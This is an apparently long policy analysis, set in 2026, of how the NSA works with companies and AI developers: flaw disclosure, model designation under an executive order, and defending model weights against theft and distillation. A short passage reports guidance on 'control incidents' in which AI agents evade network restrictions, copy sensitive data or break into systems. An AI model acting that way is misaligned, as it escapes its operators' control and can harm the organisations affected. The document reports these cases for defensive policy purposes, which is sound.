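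This gives companies a clear place to call, and it gives someone whose job is defense a strong position when GCHQ decides whether to keep a flaw secret. The conflict remains, though, because the NCSC's chief executive still works for GCHQ, which helped tap Google's cables. In late 2018 the NCSC's technical director co-wrote a proposal for letting the authorities secretly join encrypted conversations. He presented it openly as a contribution to a debate, but a maker of messaging apps could reasonably wonder whether he was serving GCHQ's defensive mission or its spying mission.

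### When cooperation becomes surveillance

Companies also hold information about their customers and employees. Guariglia worries that when the government relies on private technology, official secrecy and trade secrets combine to hide mistakes and abuses from the people they affect. He gives the example of an AI system that infers someone's links to a mosque from visits to its website, activity on its social media posts and phone location.

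The CCC's free DNS filter handles this kind of information. If an employee of the valve maker visits the website of a mosque or a cancer clinic, the filter receives the site's domain name. It needs the name for only a fraction of a second, so the privacy risk depends on who keeps a record, for how long, and whether anyone may search it for other purposes. Sending a malicious file's fingerprint to the NSA carries much less risk, because the fingerprint reveals almost nothing about the person who received the file.

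The 2015 information-sharing law addresses part of this by requiring a company to remove personal information that it knows is unrelated to a threat before it shares an indicator. But it also lets the government use what it receives to investigate some other serious crimes, so information that a company shares for defense can lead to a prosecution unrelated to hacking.

Companies might reply that the NSA doesn't need the CCC to spy on their customers. Surveillance law already lets the agency require American internet companies to hand over foreigners' messages, including those they receive from Americans. That makes a secret plan to use the CCC for surveillance less likely, but it doesn't rule out officials gradually finding new uses for data they already have.

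Some executives accept these risks because they fear other countries more. Matthew Prince, the chief executive of the internet company Cloudflare, told The Intercept that the NSA was a risk but that he worried "a lot more about the Chinese." That is a good reason to take the NSA's help with intruders, but not to give the agency information it doesn't need for that purpose.

### AI and the value of a secret flaw

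An agency can safely keep a flaw secret only while nobody else finds it. Guariglia argues that AI makes the case for disclosure decisive, because easier searching means that several people will find the same flaw independently. Healey and Daniel also think the coming surge in AI-discovered flaws requires changes to the equities process. Daniel helped run that process as President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, so he is unlikely to exaggerate its problems.

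The effect on the NSA's incentives is less clear. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* that faster discovery of flaws could leave governments with fewer usable ones. Those that remain would be worth more to a spy agency, which might fight harder to keep them secret. A flaw that used to stay usable for five years may last only five months, so a review after one year would come too late, and a limit of a few weeks would make more sense.

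The government has started collecting reports of software flaws from companies on a larger scale. Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that the White House launched in July 2026, is meant to check AI-generated reports of flaws and get repairs to users quickly. The Treasury leads it, and the law firm Steptoe lists the NSA's director among its members. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), the security expert Katie Moussouris said that so many unpatched flaws in one place would be "a juicy target for adversaries". The collection might appeal just as much to NSA analysts looking for ways into foreign networks.

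Companies still know little about what would happen to their reports. In GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*, Shane Barney, a former federal security chief, said there was little detail about legal protection for those who report flaws. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), a briefing from the law firm Wiley Rein, suggests that the terms for taking part could supply some of that detail. The terms could also prohibit using reported flaws for spying.

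CISA has already made a promise of this kind. Its 2020 directive told civilian agencies to publish rules for outsiders who find flaws in government systems. Bradbury reported in *CISA launches security bug reporting program* that CISA said it would not send the flaws it collected to the equities process. Officials normally use that process to decide whether to keep a flaw secret, so the promise makes them less likely to keep these flaws secret. The directive covers only civilian agencies, so it doesn't bind the NSA, and it is unclear whether the promise extends to Gold Eagle.

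### Which safeguards answer which worry?

| Worry | Most useful safeguard | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| The NSA uses a flaw that a company reported | A written promise that reports go straight to repair, with audits by the inspector general | Outsiders can't check the audits if they are secret |
| The NSA finds a flaw in a company's product and keeps it | Short time limits, and yearly counts of flaws kept as well as disclosed | Thieves can still steal the flaws it keeps |
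| The NSA weakens a standard | Public designs with an explanation for every fixed number | Users may ignore warnings, as they did with Dual EC after 2007 |
| The NSA taps a company's internal traffic | Encryption between data centers | Legal orders and break-ins on the computers themselves |
| Officials reuse shared data for surveillance | Sharing only indicators, quick deletion and a ban on other uses | Data the government collects in other ways |

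The promise in the first row would help the CCC most, and the NSA would lose little by making it. The agency would give up flaws that it learned about only because a company trusted it, and companies would have less reason to hide such flaws. Publishing a single yearly total of the flaws the NSA kept would also help, and would reveal almost nothing to a foreign spy.

Until the NSA makes such a promise, companies can accept its help while trusting it more in some matters than in others. The valve maker risks little by blocking a domain or installing a patch at the agency's suggestion, but the firewall maker risks much more by telling the agency about a flaw it hasn't fixed. The firewall maker could first ask the CCC about suspicious activity and describe the flaw only when the patch is ready, though it might then learn too late that hackers were already using the flaw.

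## What role does the NSA now have with AI developers?

Since June 2026 the NSA's director has had the power to decide which new AI models are good enough at hacking to need special government attention. The agency also wants to use those models, and it offers to protect their developers from theft. A developer may welcome help against Chinese hackers but not want the same agency to grade its unreleased product or use it for spying.

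### The AI Security Center's changing job

When General Nakasone announced the AI Security Center in September 2023, he said the center would help industry understand the threats to its intellectual property and work with companies to prevent them, The Washington Times (2023) reported. That May, Google's AI research company, Google DeepMind, had already told members of Congress in private that it was rethinking how it published its work because of security concerns about China.

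Nakasone also wanted the center to test AI tools for the national security agencies. The center published its first guidance, *Deploying AI Systems Securely*, in April 2024. The vendor Tech Jacks Solutions (2026) still described it as a baseline but warned that the government might revise it.

The center now takes its name from President Trump's preferred term for AI, "super intelligence" (SI). On its page about the center, the NSA says the purpose is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defense industrial base, which would exclude a company that only sells a chatbot to the public. But the NSA also lists a broader goal there of defending "the Nation's SI", which could include any American developer.

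In October 2026 the center published advice more directly relevant to developers' own work. It lists ten practices, written with CISA, NIST's AI testing center and others, for handling "control incidents" (NSA, 2026). These are incidents in which an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own, does something significant in the real world that its user didn't intend. An agent might get around network restrictions during a test, copy sensitive data to another system, or find a flaw in a computer and break in. The practices cover preparing for, detecting, containing and recovering from such incidents.

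The danger here comes from the developer's own model, not from the thieves the center promised to help with in 2023. The subject was topical because rogue agents had breached companies that summer, according to *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026).

### What Executive Order 14409 does

The order grew out of concern about Claude Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic that could find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software. When Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, it held back the public release and gave a preview to 150 organizations involved in cyber defense so that they could start patching.

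An early version of the order would have given the government 90 days with such models. Trump rejected it in May, hours before he was due to sign it, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. The version he signed on June 2 allows up to 30 days. His adviser David Sacks called the change "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases, according to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA*.

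The White House order requires the Treasury, the NSA and CISA to develop a classified benchmark, a set of tests that measures how well a model can hack. They must also set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Under the order, the NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting other officials, including the director of CISA.

That phrase is ambiguous. Most accounts take it to mean that the director decides which models are covered. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) concludes that the director both sets the standard and applies it. In a letter to two White House officials, Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, interpreted the order as letting the director decide when to share test results with developers (Budd 2026). The order defines a covered frontier model only by the secret threshold.

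Developers of covered models can then give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to "other trusted partners", such as a bank that would use it to find flaws in its own systems. These partners get access before the model is published, and the order doesn't limit how long that early access lasts. Some reports instead describe the government's access as 30 days before publication. The order leaves the framework to set conditions on the government's access, covering confidentiality, intellectual property and use.

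The order also bars using this part to require a license or permit for developing or releasing a model. The legal site Just Security argued that the administration couldn't lawfully have required one without authority from Congress.

### One model on its way to release

Suppose a developer is finishing a model that turns out to be very good at breaking into computers. Under the order, it would go through these steps:

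| Step | What happens | Can the developer refuse? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Early testing | The developer asks whether its unfinished model is covered and lets the government test it | Yes |
| 2. Designation | The NSA's director decides whether the model passes the secret threshold | No |
| 3. Government access | Agencies examine the model for up to 30 days | Yes |
| 4. Trusted partners | The developer and the government choose who gets the model early | Yes, and it can choose partners by itself |
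| 5. Public release | The developer releases the model | The order requires no permission |

Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, described the problem with step 2 in a post that Breaking Defense quoted: "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label."

He is right about a model that is already on sale, because the NSA can test it like any other customer. Before release, the agency can hardly run its benchmark without access to the model. A developer that refuses step 1 can therefore probably avoid the label until launch, when the chance for early access has passed. The order attaches no penalty to the label, but customers might see it as a warning and officials might treat the company differently. The developer might also never learn its score, since the government shares results only "as appropriate".

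Refusal also creates practical problems for the government. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers stay out, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days isn't long enough to find the risks. Companies that take part may face probing questions about how they designed and trained their models.

### How voluntary has it been?

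Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, which forced the company to withdraw the models from public use. According to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026), the shutdown lasted nineteen days. On June 26 OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration cleared the wider launch in July.

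*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, argues that these steps together amount to licensing. The think tank accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but sees it as an implicit threat to every other developer. De Mooy thinks the companies probably judged that resisting would be worse for them than complying.

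These episodes show that a developer can't judge the risk of refusing from the order alone. In the hypothetical case, the company could lawfully skip steps 1, 3 and 4, and another department could still stop the release. The episodes don't show that the order is in effect a licensing requirement, because the Commerce Department acted under export law that predates the order, and OpenAI agreed to a request.

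The detailed framework might settle some of this, but the White House decided not to publish it. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to release it on September 9, about a month after officials had finished it. It was still secret the next day, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In mid-October Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, could still only ask which models it covered and who had access to it. (He also wrote the think tank's article, so the two are not independent criticisms.)

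Reporters have learned that the framework leaves out open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who said it "was never going to be the right tool" for Chinese open models such as Kimi K3 and Qwen. A voluntary program can't do much about developers who have no reason to cooperate. The exclusion makes less sense for American open models. If testers find that a closed model is dangerous, its developer can restrict it even after launch, but nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it, so testing before release should matter more for open models.

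### The request to pause encryption research

A December report suggests the government's influence extends beyond finished models. At least three companies had told the NSA and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), NIST's AI testing center, that they were progressing much faster than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) names Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google. The companies hadn't broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power.

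The administration asked AI companies to pause AI-enabled encryption research, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it. It is unclear whether all the companies did. *NSA told AI labs to halt AI-enabled encryption research* (Wheatley, 2026) described this as an instruction from the NSA and reported that the agency was considering tighter restrictions. Whether it was a request or an instruction matters because Executive Order 14409 does not give the NSA authority to stop research.

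This was also the kind of exchange the CCC was built for. The companies knew something the NSA could not easily have learned on its own, and the agency then warned the public and published advice on moving to stronger encryption. VandeHei reports that all three companies welcomed this. OpenAI and Anthropic said in a joint statement that the weaknesses they had found posed no immediate threat and did not affect the new standards designed to withstand quantum computers. Still, the companies were telling the government's main codebreakers about possible ways to break codes, so they had to trust the agency's defensive side.

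VandeHei goes further, writing that the NSA occasionally slows unreleased models and that the administration has "rejected or pulled back several models". He compares this to a secret regulatory regime, though he approves of the cooperation overall. He doesn't name the models or his sources, so it's unclear whether the NSA made these decisions or only advised on them. If he is right, developers have less freedom at step 5 in the table than the order's text suggests.

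### A clearinghouse for software flaws

Gold Eagle also comes from this order, which requires it to coordinate both the search for flaws and the repairs. AI has made this coordination more useful. If five companies use their models to scan the same free logging component, the volunteers who maintain it may get five reports of one flaw and forty reports of flaws that don't exist, while nobody checks another component. A clearinghouse could divide up the scanning, merge duplicate reports and tell the volunteers which to deal with first.

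Gold Eagle can't order anyone to fix a flaw. When it launched in July, the administration hadn't said which agency would run it day to day, how it would protect sensitive data or how it would fit with CISA's existing programs, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The Congressional Research Service noted that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for it for fiscal year 2027. Experts told Cybersecurity Dive that the government's promises were overblown but that the program could help organizations decide what to patch first.

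### The NSA as a user of AI

Three days after the order, Trump signed a directive on AI for national security. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) calls for "deep, proactive partnerships with industry" and tells agencies to get the most advanced models to their staff without delay. It also tells them to buy from several suppliers so that they don't depend on one.

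"We want access to all the models," the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said at an event in late August. Defense One's *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* explains that "access" could mean using a model through the company's own service, running a copy inside a government system, or receiving it for security testing. Kosiba didn't name any companies or say whether one had already provided an unreleased model, so his remark is weak evidence of what access the agency already has.

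Some of the intended work is ordinary intelligence analysis. The NSA collects more foreign communications and electronic signals than its analysts can read. David Imbordino, the agency's cybersecurity chief, said AI could help analysts sort through it all and get "to the nuggets" faster, according to Defense One's *NSA wants AI to help analysts sift vast data troves*. Kosiba said people would still have to check that the agency's use of AI complied with the law.

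Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how awkward such a relationship can become. In February 2026 the company questioned the reported use of its Claude model to plan combat operations against Venezuela and Iran. It refused to relax some of its limits on military use, and the Pentagon declared it a "supply chain risk", which threatened its government business. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action.

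Meanwhile the NSA kept using Anthropic's technology for both of its missions, cybersecurity and signals intelligence. Defense One cites a New York Times report that the agency was using versions of Mythos experimentally to test the defenses of American military networks, and evaluating how well the model could find weaknesses in Chinese, Russian, North Korean and Iranian networks.

NSPM-11 allows such exceptions. It says that no company should be able to disable or significantly change an AI system the government depends on without the government's approval. Agencies must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the memorandum's policies, but they can grant waivers of up to a year. Breaking Defense's *Trump memo on AI aims to avoid repeat of Anthropic debacle* linked the waivers to the NSA's use of Mythos.

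Commerce's export controls also hindered the government's own work. While they were in force, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5, even though the agency was supposed to help decide how dangerous such models were.

### Protection from theft

In line with Nakasone's original promise, NSPM-11 also gave the NSA and several other agencies until early October 2026 to develop partnerships with "willing" companies to help secure the most advanced American AI. The NSA was to do this work through its AI Security Center. The help could include threat intelligence, joint exercises in which specialists attack a system to test it, staff vetting, data center security, and technical support like that given to defense contractors.

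This is voluntary and closer to the CCC's existing work than grading models is. But the center's page and its October announcement don't name any participants, so it is hard to tell how much help developers have received.

In at least one public product, a warning issued in September, the NSA, FBI and CISA said that AI companies based in China were using distillation to copy American models. *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (Kelley, 2026) quotes the agencies calling the tactics "aggressive, malicious, and targeted". *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) points out that the copiers study a model's reasoning as well as training on its answers. They need an account with the developer but don't need to break into its network. Stopping them therefore depends partly on spotting suspicious customers, which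 a developer can do better than the NSA.

### The accord, the task force and CISA

On September 29 the White House announced an accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president presented it as a sign that the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them.

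A few days later Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's dealings with AI companies, operators of critical infrastructure and civil society groups. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the task force had adopted its charter by mid-October. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI almost certainly influenced that choice, because Clayton oversees the intelligence agencies.

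Officials from the task force met the six companies in early December, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The companies have until December 31 to hire outside auditors. Deadlines for standards on internal controls and for board reviews follow in January, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). If the auditors publish anything useful, outsiders could learn more from it than from the NSA's classified tests, although the companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them.

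*White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) described CISA as "nowhere to be seen" in the task force when Trump announced it. The absence is odd because the task force is supposed to work with critical infrastructure, which is CISA's field. CISA was also still short of staff and rebuilding its core teams.

CISA still has a role in AI policy. Under the order, it helps design the benchmark and the framework, and it can advise the NSA's director on which models to cover. It also signed the September warning and the October guidance. But the NSA makes the main decision on a model, and the task force answers to an intelligence chief, so AI developers now have more reason to contact intelligence officials than civilian ones.

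### Judging, using and protecting

The measures are easier to assess when sorted by purpose, because a company might reasonably accept some and refuse others.

| Measure | Main purpose |
|---|---|
| Classified benchmark and "covered" label | Judging a model's dangers |
| Government access for up to 30 days | Judging, and perhaps learning to use the model |
| October guidance on incidents | Judging a model without losing control of it |
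| Accord with six companies | Judging, by the companies and their auditors |
| Early access for trusted partners | Using models to defend infrastructure |
| Gold Eagle | Using AI's discoveries to repair software |
| NSPM-11's rules on buying AI | Using models for intelligence and war |
| NSPM-11's security partnerships | Protecting developers from theft |
| September warning on distillation | Protecting developers from theft |
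| Request to pause encryption research | Limiting a danger, and keeping the results from China |

The 30-day access is the hardest to classify. The Congressional Research Service expects agencies to use it to look for both offensive and defensive applications. An NSA specialist who spends a month testing whether a model can break into a power company's network will also learn how to make it do so. The framework could forbid the agency from using that knowledge in its own operations, but developers' customers and rivals can't read the framework to check.

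### Should the NSA set the test and mark it?

A developer that disagrees with the NSA's judgment has no published way to challenge it. The Federation of American Scientists objects that the same official sets the standard and applies it, so nobody outside is responsible for catching mistakes. It wants research centers that already work for the Defense Department, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the tests, while cleared officials keep the final decision. These centers don't depend on AI developers for money, but they do depend on the government, and the NSA is part of the Defense Department. They would therefore be better placed to find technical errors than to resist pressure from officials.

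De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable but objects to the lack of rules. She wants the government to publish which capabilities make a model subject to review, give developers written reasons for its decisions and let them appeal to another authority. She argues that if the review period runs out, the developer should be free to release the model unless officials can point to a legal power to stop it. She also wants the government to report each year how many models it reviewed, how long the reviews took and how they ended.

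Her best precedent is export control. For decades the government published the encryption key lengths and computer speeds that brought a product under the rules, while keeping its own assessment methods secret. An equivalent for AI is harder to write. An earlier federal threshold was 10²⁶ computing operations used in training, a total that a company can calculate in advance. But additional training can make a model much better at hacking while adding little to that total. A published list of abilities, such as breaking into a defended network without human help, would reflect the danger more accurately.

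The argument for using the NSA is based on its knowledge. Budd praised its "world-class cybersecurity expertise", and VandeHei considers it the only federal agency with the skills and staff to test the top models in this way. NSA staff who break into foreign networks should be good at telling a model that repeats well-known tricks from one that could help a hostile state. Classifying the questions also makes sense. Publishing a test that used real unpatched flaws would reveal them to hackers, and developers could train their models to do well or badly on any test they had already seen.

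This is a good reason for the NSA to run secret tests, but it doesn't justify making the agency the only judge or keeping the number of models it has labeled secret.

CAISI had been more open about its testing and published evaluations of the Chinese company DeepSeek's models. Its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI gave it access to their new models before release, though those agreements didn't provide for publishing the results either. In June the administration reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing its findings. Budd asked the White House to let CAISI keep working alongside the NSA and publish what it could. Its published results would give outsiders at least a rough check on the secret benchmark. If CAISI found a model mediocre at hacking and the NSA's director still declared it covered, the developer and Congress would have a reason to question the decision.

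## Does such a partnership suit AI developers facing state espionage?

A developer might let the NSA evaluate its models if the agency could also protect them from foreign spies. NSPM-11 directs the NSA to offer developers much the same help that defense contractors get, which is mostly information and advice. How much this would protect developers depends on what spies want to steal and how they would try to steal it.

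### What a foreign state could want

The obvious target for spies is a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model. Anyone who copies them can run the model without having paid to train it. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centers, Thiergart (2025) warned that thieves could also remove a model's safety training, so a stolen copy might help with attacks that the original refuses to assist. She considered training methods even harder to protect, because a valuable one may fit in a few lines of code. Lohn (2026), testifying to a congressional commission on China, also named as targets the know-how of experienced staff and the chips that models run on.

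A state that steals a model already on sale remains months behind the leading developers. *The Hidden AI Frontier*, an essay on unreleased models, points out that catching up would require stealing one from inside the company that built it. The most attractive targets are therefore the unfinished models that the NSA wants to test.

A company can also imitate a model through distillation, without breaking into the developer's systems. The technique is often legitimate. For example, Toner (2026) told a Senate committee that Google makes its cheaper Gemini Flash models by distilling its larger ones. The disputed cases involve imitators who use false accounts to get around a developer's terms.

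### What has happened so far

Most of the public evidence concerns copying. In February 2026 OpenAI accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models through "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines", according to Mahmood, a witness before the House committee that received the complaint. In April the White House accused China-backed groups of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). *US Flags Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation by Chinese Firms* (2026) reported that officials also planned to share intelligence with American developers.

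The September warning was much more specific. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies accuse the six of extracting billions of tokens (short pieces of text) from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since late 2024. Moonshot allegedly used data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

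Some of the detail looks careless. The agencies say DeepSeek copied a number of models between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI didn't release until August 2025. Either the copying went on for longer or the list is wrong.

The agencies also say only that the Chinese government was likely aware of the campaigns. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* points out that this does not mean the government directed them, and reports that a Chinese embassy spokesman dismissed the allegations as an attack on China's AI development. The campaigns may be commercial ones that the state tolerates. Just Security argues that the US government has its own reason to act even so, because the copied abilities could reach the Chinese military.

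Publicly known thefts from inside the companies are fewer. Thiergart cites a Chinese engineer at Google who took more than 500 documents about chip design. In 2023 a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from mid-2026. Nobody has publicly shown that a foreign state has stolen the weights of a leading American model, though the best hackers would try to leave no evidence.

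### RAND's five security levels

Most discussions of AI security use a scale from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the RAND Corporation, an American research organization. A system's level depends on the strongest attackers it would probably stop. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) gives the definitions, here in simpler words:

| Level | What the system can probably stop |
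|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Most professionals who make a moderate effort or aren't after this target in particular |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| SL4 | Most standard operations by the leading hacking organizations, such as state agencies |
| SL5 | Most of the top-priority operations by the best of those organizations |

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) describes the attacker at the top of the scale as the equivalent of 1,000 experts who work for years, spend up to $1 billion and use access that their state has built up over decades.

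*Implications of the AI security gap* reports that the experts RAND consulted disagreed about what the upper security levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the best state hackers. A company could therefore follow every SL5 recommendation and still not be safe from those hackers.

Estimates of AI developers' security have risen. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, wrote that no company met SL3. In May 2025 Thiergart thought most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving toward SL3, though some were much lower. About a year later, *Closing the AI Security Gap* put them at roughly SL3. All three estimates come from outsiders, and companies have good reason not to publish the details needed to check them. If the latest estimate is right, the leading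 developers can probably stop criminals but not a state that makes their weights a priority.

The companies' own plans also suggest a gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Google DeepMind's framework, which sets protections at about SL2 for dangerous misuse. Google DeepMind recommends SL4 for models that can automate AI research, but says the whole field would have to adopt it.

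Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, updated in October 2026, sets July 2027 as the target for a major hardening of the company's internal systems. Anthropic also thinks its AI could plausibly automate the work of top research teams as soon as early 2027. Its models could therefore become much more valuable to a thief several months before the stronger defenses are ready.

### Four ways to steal a model, and what the NSA could do about each

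If a foreign hacker stole an engineer's password and started copying a model's weights, the NSA might already know the address of the computer collecting the data, or the flaw that let the hacker in, and could warn the company about either. It could also test the company's defenses. Banerjee and Aarne (2026), in *AI Integrity*, recommend that teams from the intelligence agencies try to break into developers' systems. A company can hire private testers, but NSA staff are more likely to know which methods foreign services currently use.

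After the test, the company still has to pay for the repairs, and it may need a different kind of network. Thiergart and colleagues want the weights kept in an isolated enclave with a physical limit on how much data can leave. A thief could copy two terabytes of weights in about 27 minutes over a link of 10 gigabits per second. If the hardware let out only one megabyte per second, the theft would take 23 days, which gives the defenders time to notice.

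Such isolation slows down the company's own researchers too. In May 2026 Anthropic doubted that isolated networks would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built a prototype and planned to run some models in isolated environments soon, but it had put little effort into physical security to match. An NSA warning might persuade executives to accept the slowdown, but wouldn't reduce it.

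A compromised supplier lets an attacker avoid the developer's strongest defenses. In April 2026, Anthropic learned from an outside tip that a few contractors at data-labelling companies, which prepare training material, had exploited a flaw to get a key to its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. The access had been open for several weeks, but Anthropic contained it within 90 minutes of finding out, and nobody took any weights.

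The NSA would probably have missed this case, since contractors misusing a key leave little trace in foreign intelligence. It could do more if a state were behind the attack, as when the CCC helped a company spot a Volt Typhoon hacker targeting a software supplier. But the NSA can't make a labelling company check its staff. It also can't quickly provide the protections that Thiergart and colleagues want for AI chips, because chipmakers need years to develop those protections.

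An insider may not have to break in. The NSA might intercept a message in which a foreign service discusses recruiting an engineer, and the FBI could then warn her employer. The NSA can do little else, because it isn't allowed to monitor networks inside the United States. NSPM-11 lists staff vetting among the kinds of help agencies may offer. But Thiergart judged government security clearances too slow for the AI industry, and noted that many of its technical staff aren't US citizens and would be hard to replace.

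The draft SL5 standard proposes private vetting instead. The vetting has five levels, and for the most sensitive jobs it includes interviews with employees and their references. Two people would also have to approve critical operations on the most valuable models. Thiergart and colleagues consider this the closest a private company can get to government clearances, but they leave open whether it would be enough against a state.

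In mass querying, the thief is a customer. The September advisory describes "transfer stations", resellers that hide where requests come from. Suppose one sends a million questions through 2,000 accounts spread across four developers. Each account sends only 500, so it could look like an ordinary busy customer's. The developers could see the pattern more easily by comparing payment details and network addresses, and the NSA could add addresses it has linked to a Chinese company.

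The developers hold most of the evidence in such cases, so information flows mostly from them to the government. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) covers distillation among other kinds of misuse, and the company shared intelligence on its cases with authorities and other companies where it thought this appropriate. The NSA can't close the accounts used for distillation, and naming the copiers may not stop them. In *U.S. Vows to Fight Distillation Attacks*, Uren (2026) doubted that the government's plan would worry Chinese AI companies much.

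The agencies also advised developers to subtly alter the answers they give suspected copiers. The Next Web objects that a wrongly suspected customer would get worse answers without knowing it. The developer would bear the blame for that, so it should decide how sure it needs to be before altering answers.

### How far the earlier forums are a guide

The early ESF is an encouraging precedent in some ways. It included about a dozen companies, and a few of them could fix the BIOS for almost everyone. Only six companies signed the White House accord on AI, so their security chiefs could also meet as a small group. The state most likely to steal from AI developers is also one that the NSA has watched for decades.

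The BIOS repair was simpler than protecting model weights would be, however. Computer makers learned something new from the secret briefing, whereas AI developers already write publicly about the theft of weights. A signed update hardly changed how anyone used a laptop, but an isolated network would change every researcher's working day. The NSA's data might also add little to the defenses of leading AI developers, which can afford good security. In the 2011 pilot, the data caught little that large defense contractors would have missed.

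AI developers also depend less on the military than most companies in the NSA's forums. A firm that makes submarine valves depends mainly on the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. An AI developer may have millions of users abroad, and a European hospital could reasonably ask what the NSA's specialists saw while testing the servers that process its questions. Foreign engineers might be unable to attend classified briefings about defenses they are supposed to build.

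Rivalry also makes frank discussion harder. Intel, HP and Microsoft made different parts of the same computer, so each benefited when the others fixed flaws in theirs. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google sell competing models, and if one of them told a joint meeting about a break-in, its rivals could use that to win over its customers.

The NSA is also a customer with an unusual interest in the product. By June, about six Anthropic engineers were working at the agency to adapt Mythos for intelligence purposes, according to a *Financial Times* report that relied on anonymous sources and was summarized by Small Wars Journal (2026). According to the summary, any use in offensive operations is unconfirmed.

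The NSA has a strong reason to protect a model that American spies use, since China could study a stolen copy to learn what the spies can do with it. But specialists who test a developer's defenses also learn how to get past them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has used such knowledge to take a model. A company that had refused to sell to the agency might still worry, because the NSA reportedly tapped the private cables between Google's data centers.

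A contract could reduce the conflict. In May officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the government and Anthropic were finalizing a classified contract for the NSA's continued access, with a provision to keep the model from being used on Americans' data. The White House wanted the contract to be a template for other companies. When the NSA protects a developer, a similar provision could forbid it to use what it learns for any other purpose.

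### Could an AI developer use the CCC?

Some developers probably qualify for the CCC's free services. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, so a contract like Anthropic's would seem to meet the eligibility rule. The Pentagon's "supply chain risk" label for Anthropic might complicate its eligibility, though. A developer that sold only to the public wouldn't qualify, but it could still seek help through the AI Security Center.

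It is unclear whether any AI developer has enrolled. NSA names no companies on the center's page, so OpenAI or Google could be enrolled without appearing there. Defense One quotes the agency's deputy director as saying in August that there were "a lot of conversations" with industry, especially leading AI developers, but those conversations may not have led any of them to enroll.

A domain filter and a scan for unpatched servers would help a large AI developer less than a machine shop. They could be more useful to the developer's small suppliers, such as a data-labelling company, but many of these suppliers presumably do no defense work, so they can't enroll. Opening the services to them would be a cheap improvement.

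### What could be used instead, or as well

The main alternatives differ in how soon they could start and whether companies could refuse to take part. The table gives rough judgments, because nobody has properly tried most of these alternatives with AI developers.

| Option | Speed | Enforceability | Independence | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSA partnership | Weeks or months | None | Weak, because the NSA also uses the models | Low for developers |
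| Binding standards | Probably years | Strong, with inspectors and penalties | Good, if the regulator doesn't use the models | High, mostly for developers |
| Contractor-style certification | A year or more | Only over companies that want government business | Depends on who inspects | High, mostly for developers |
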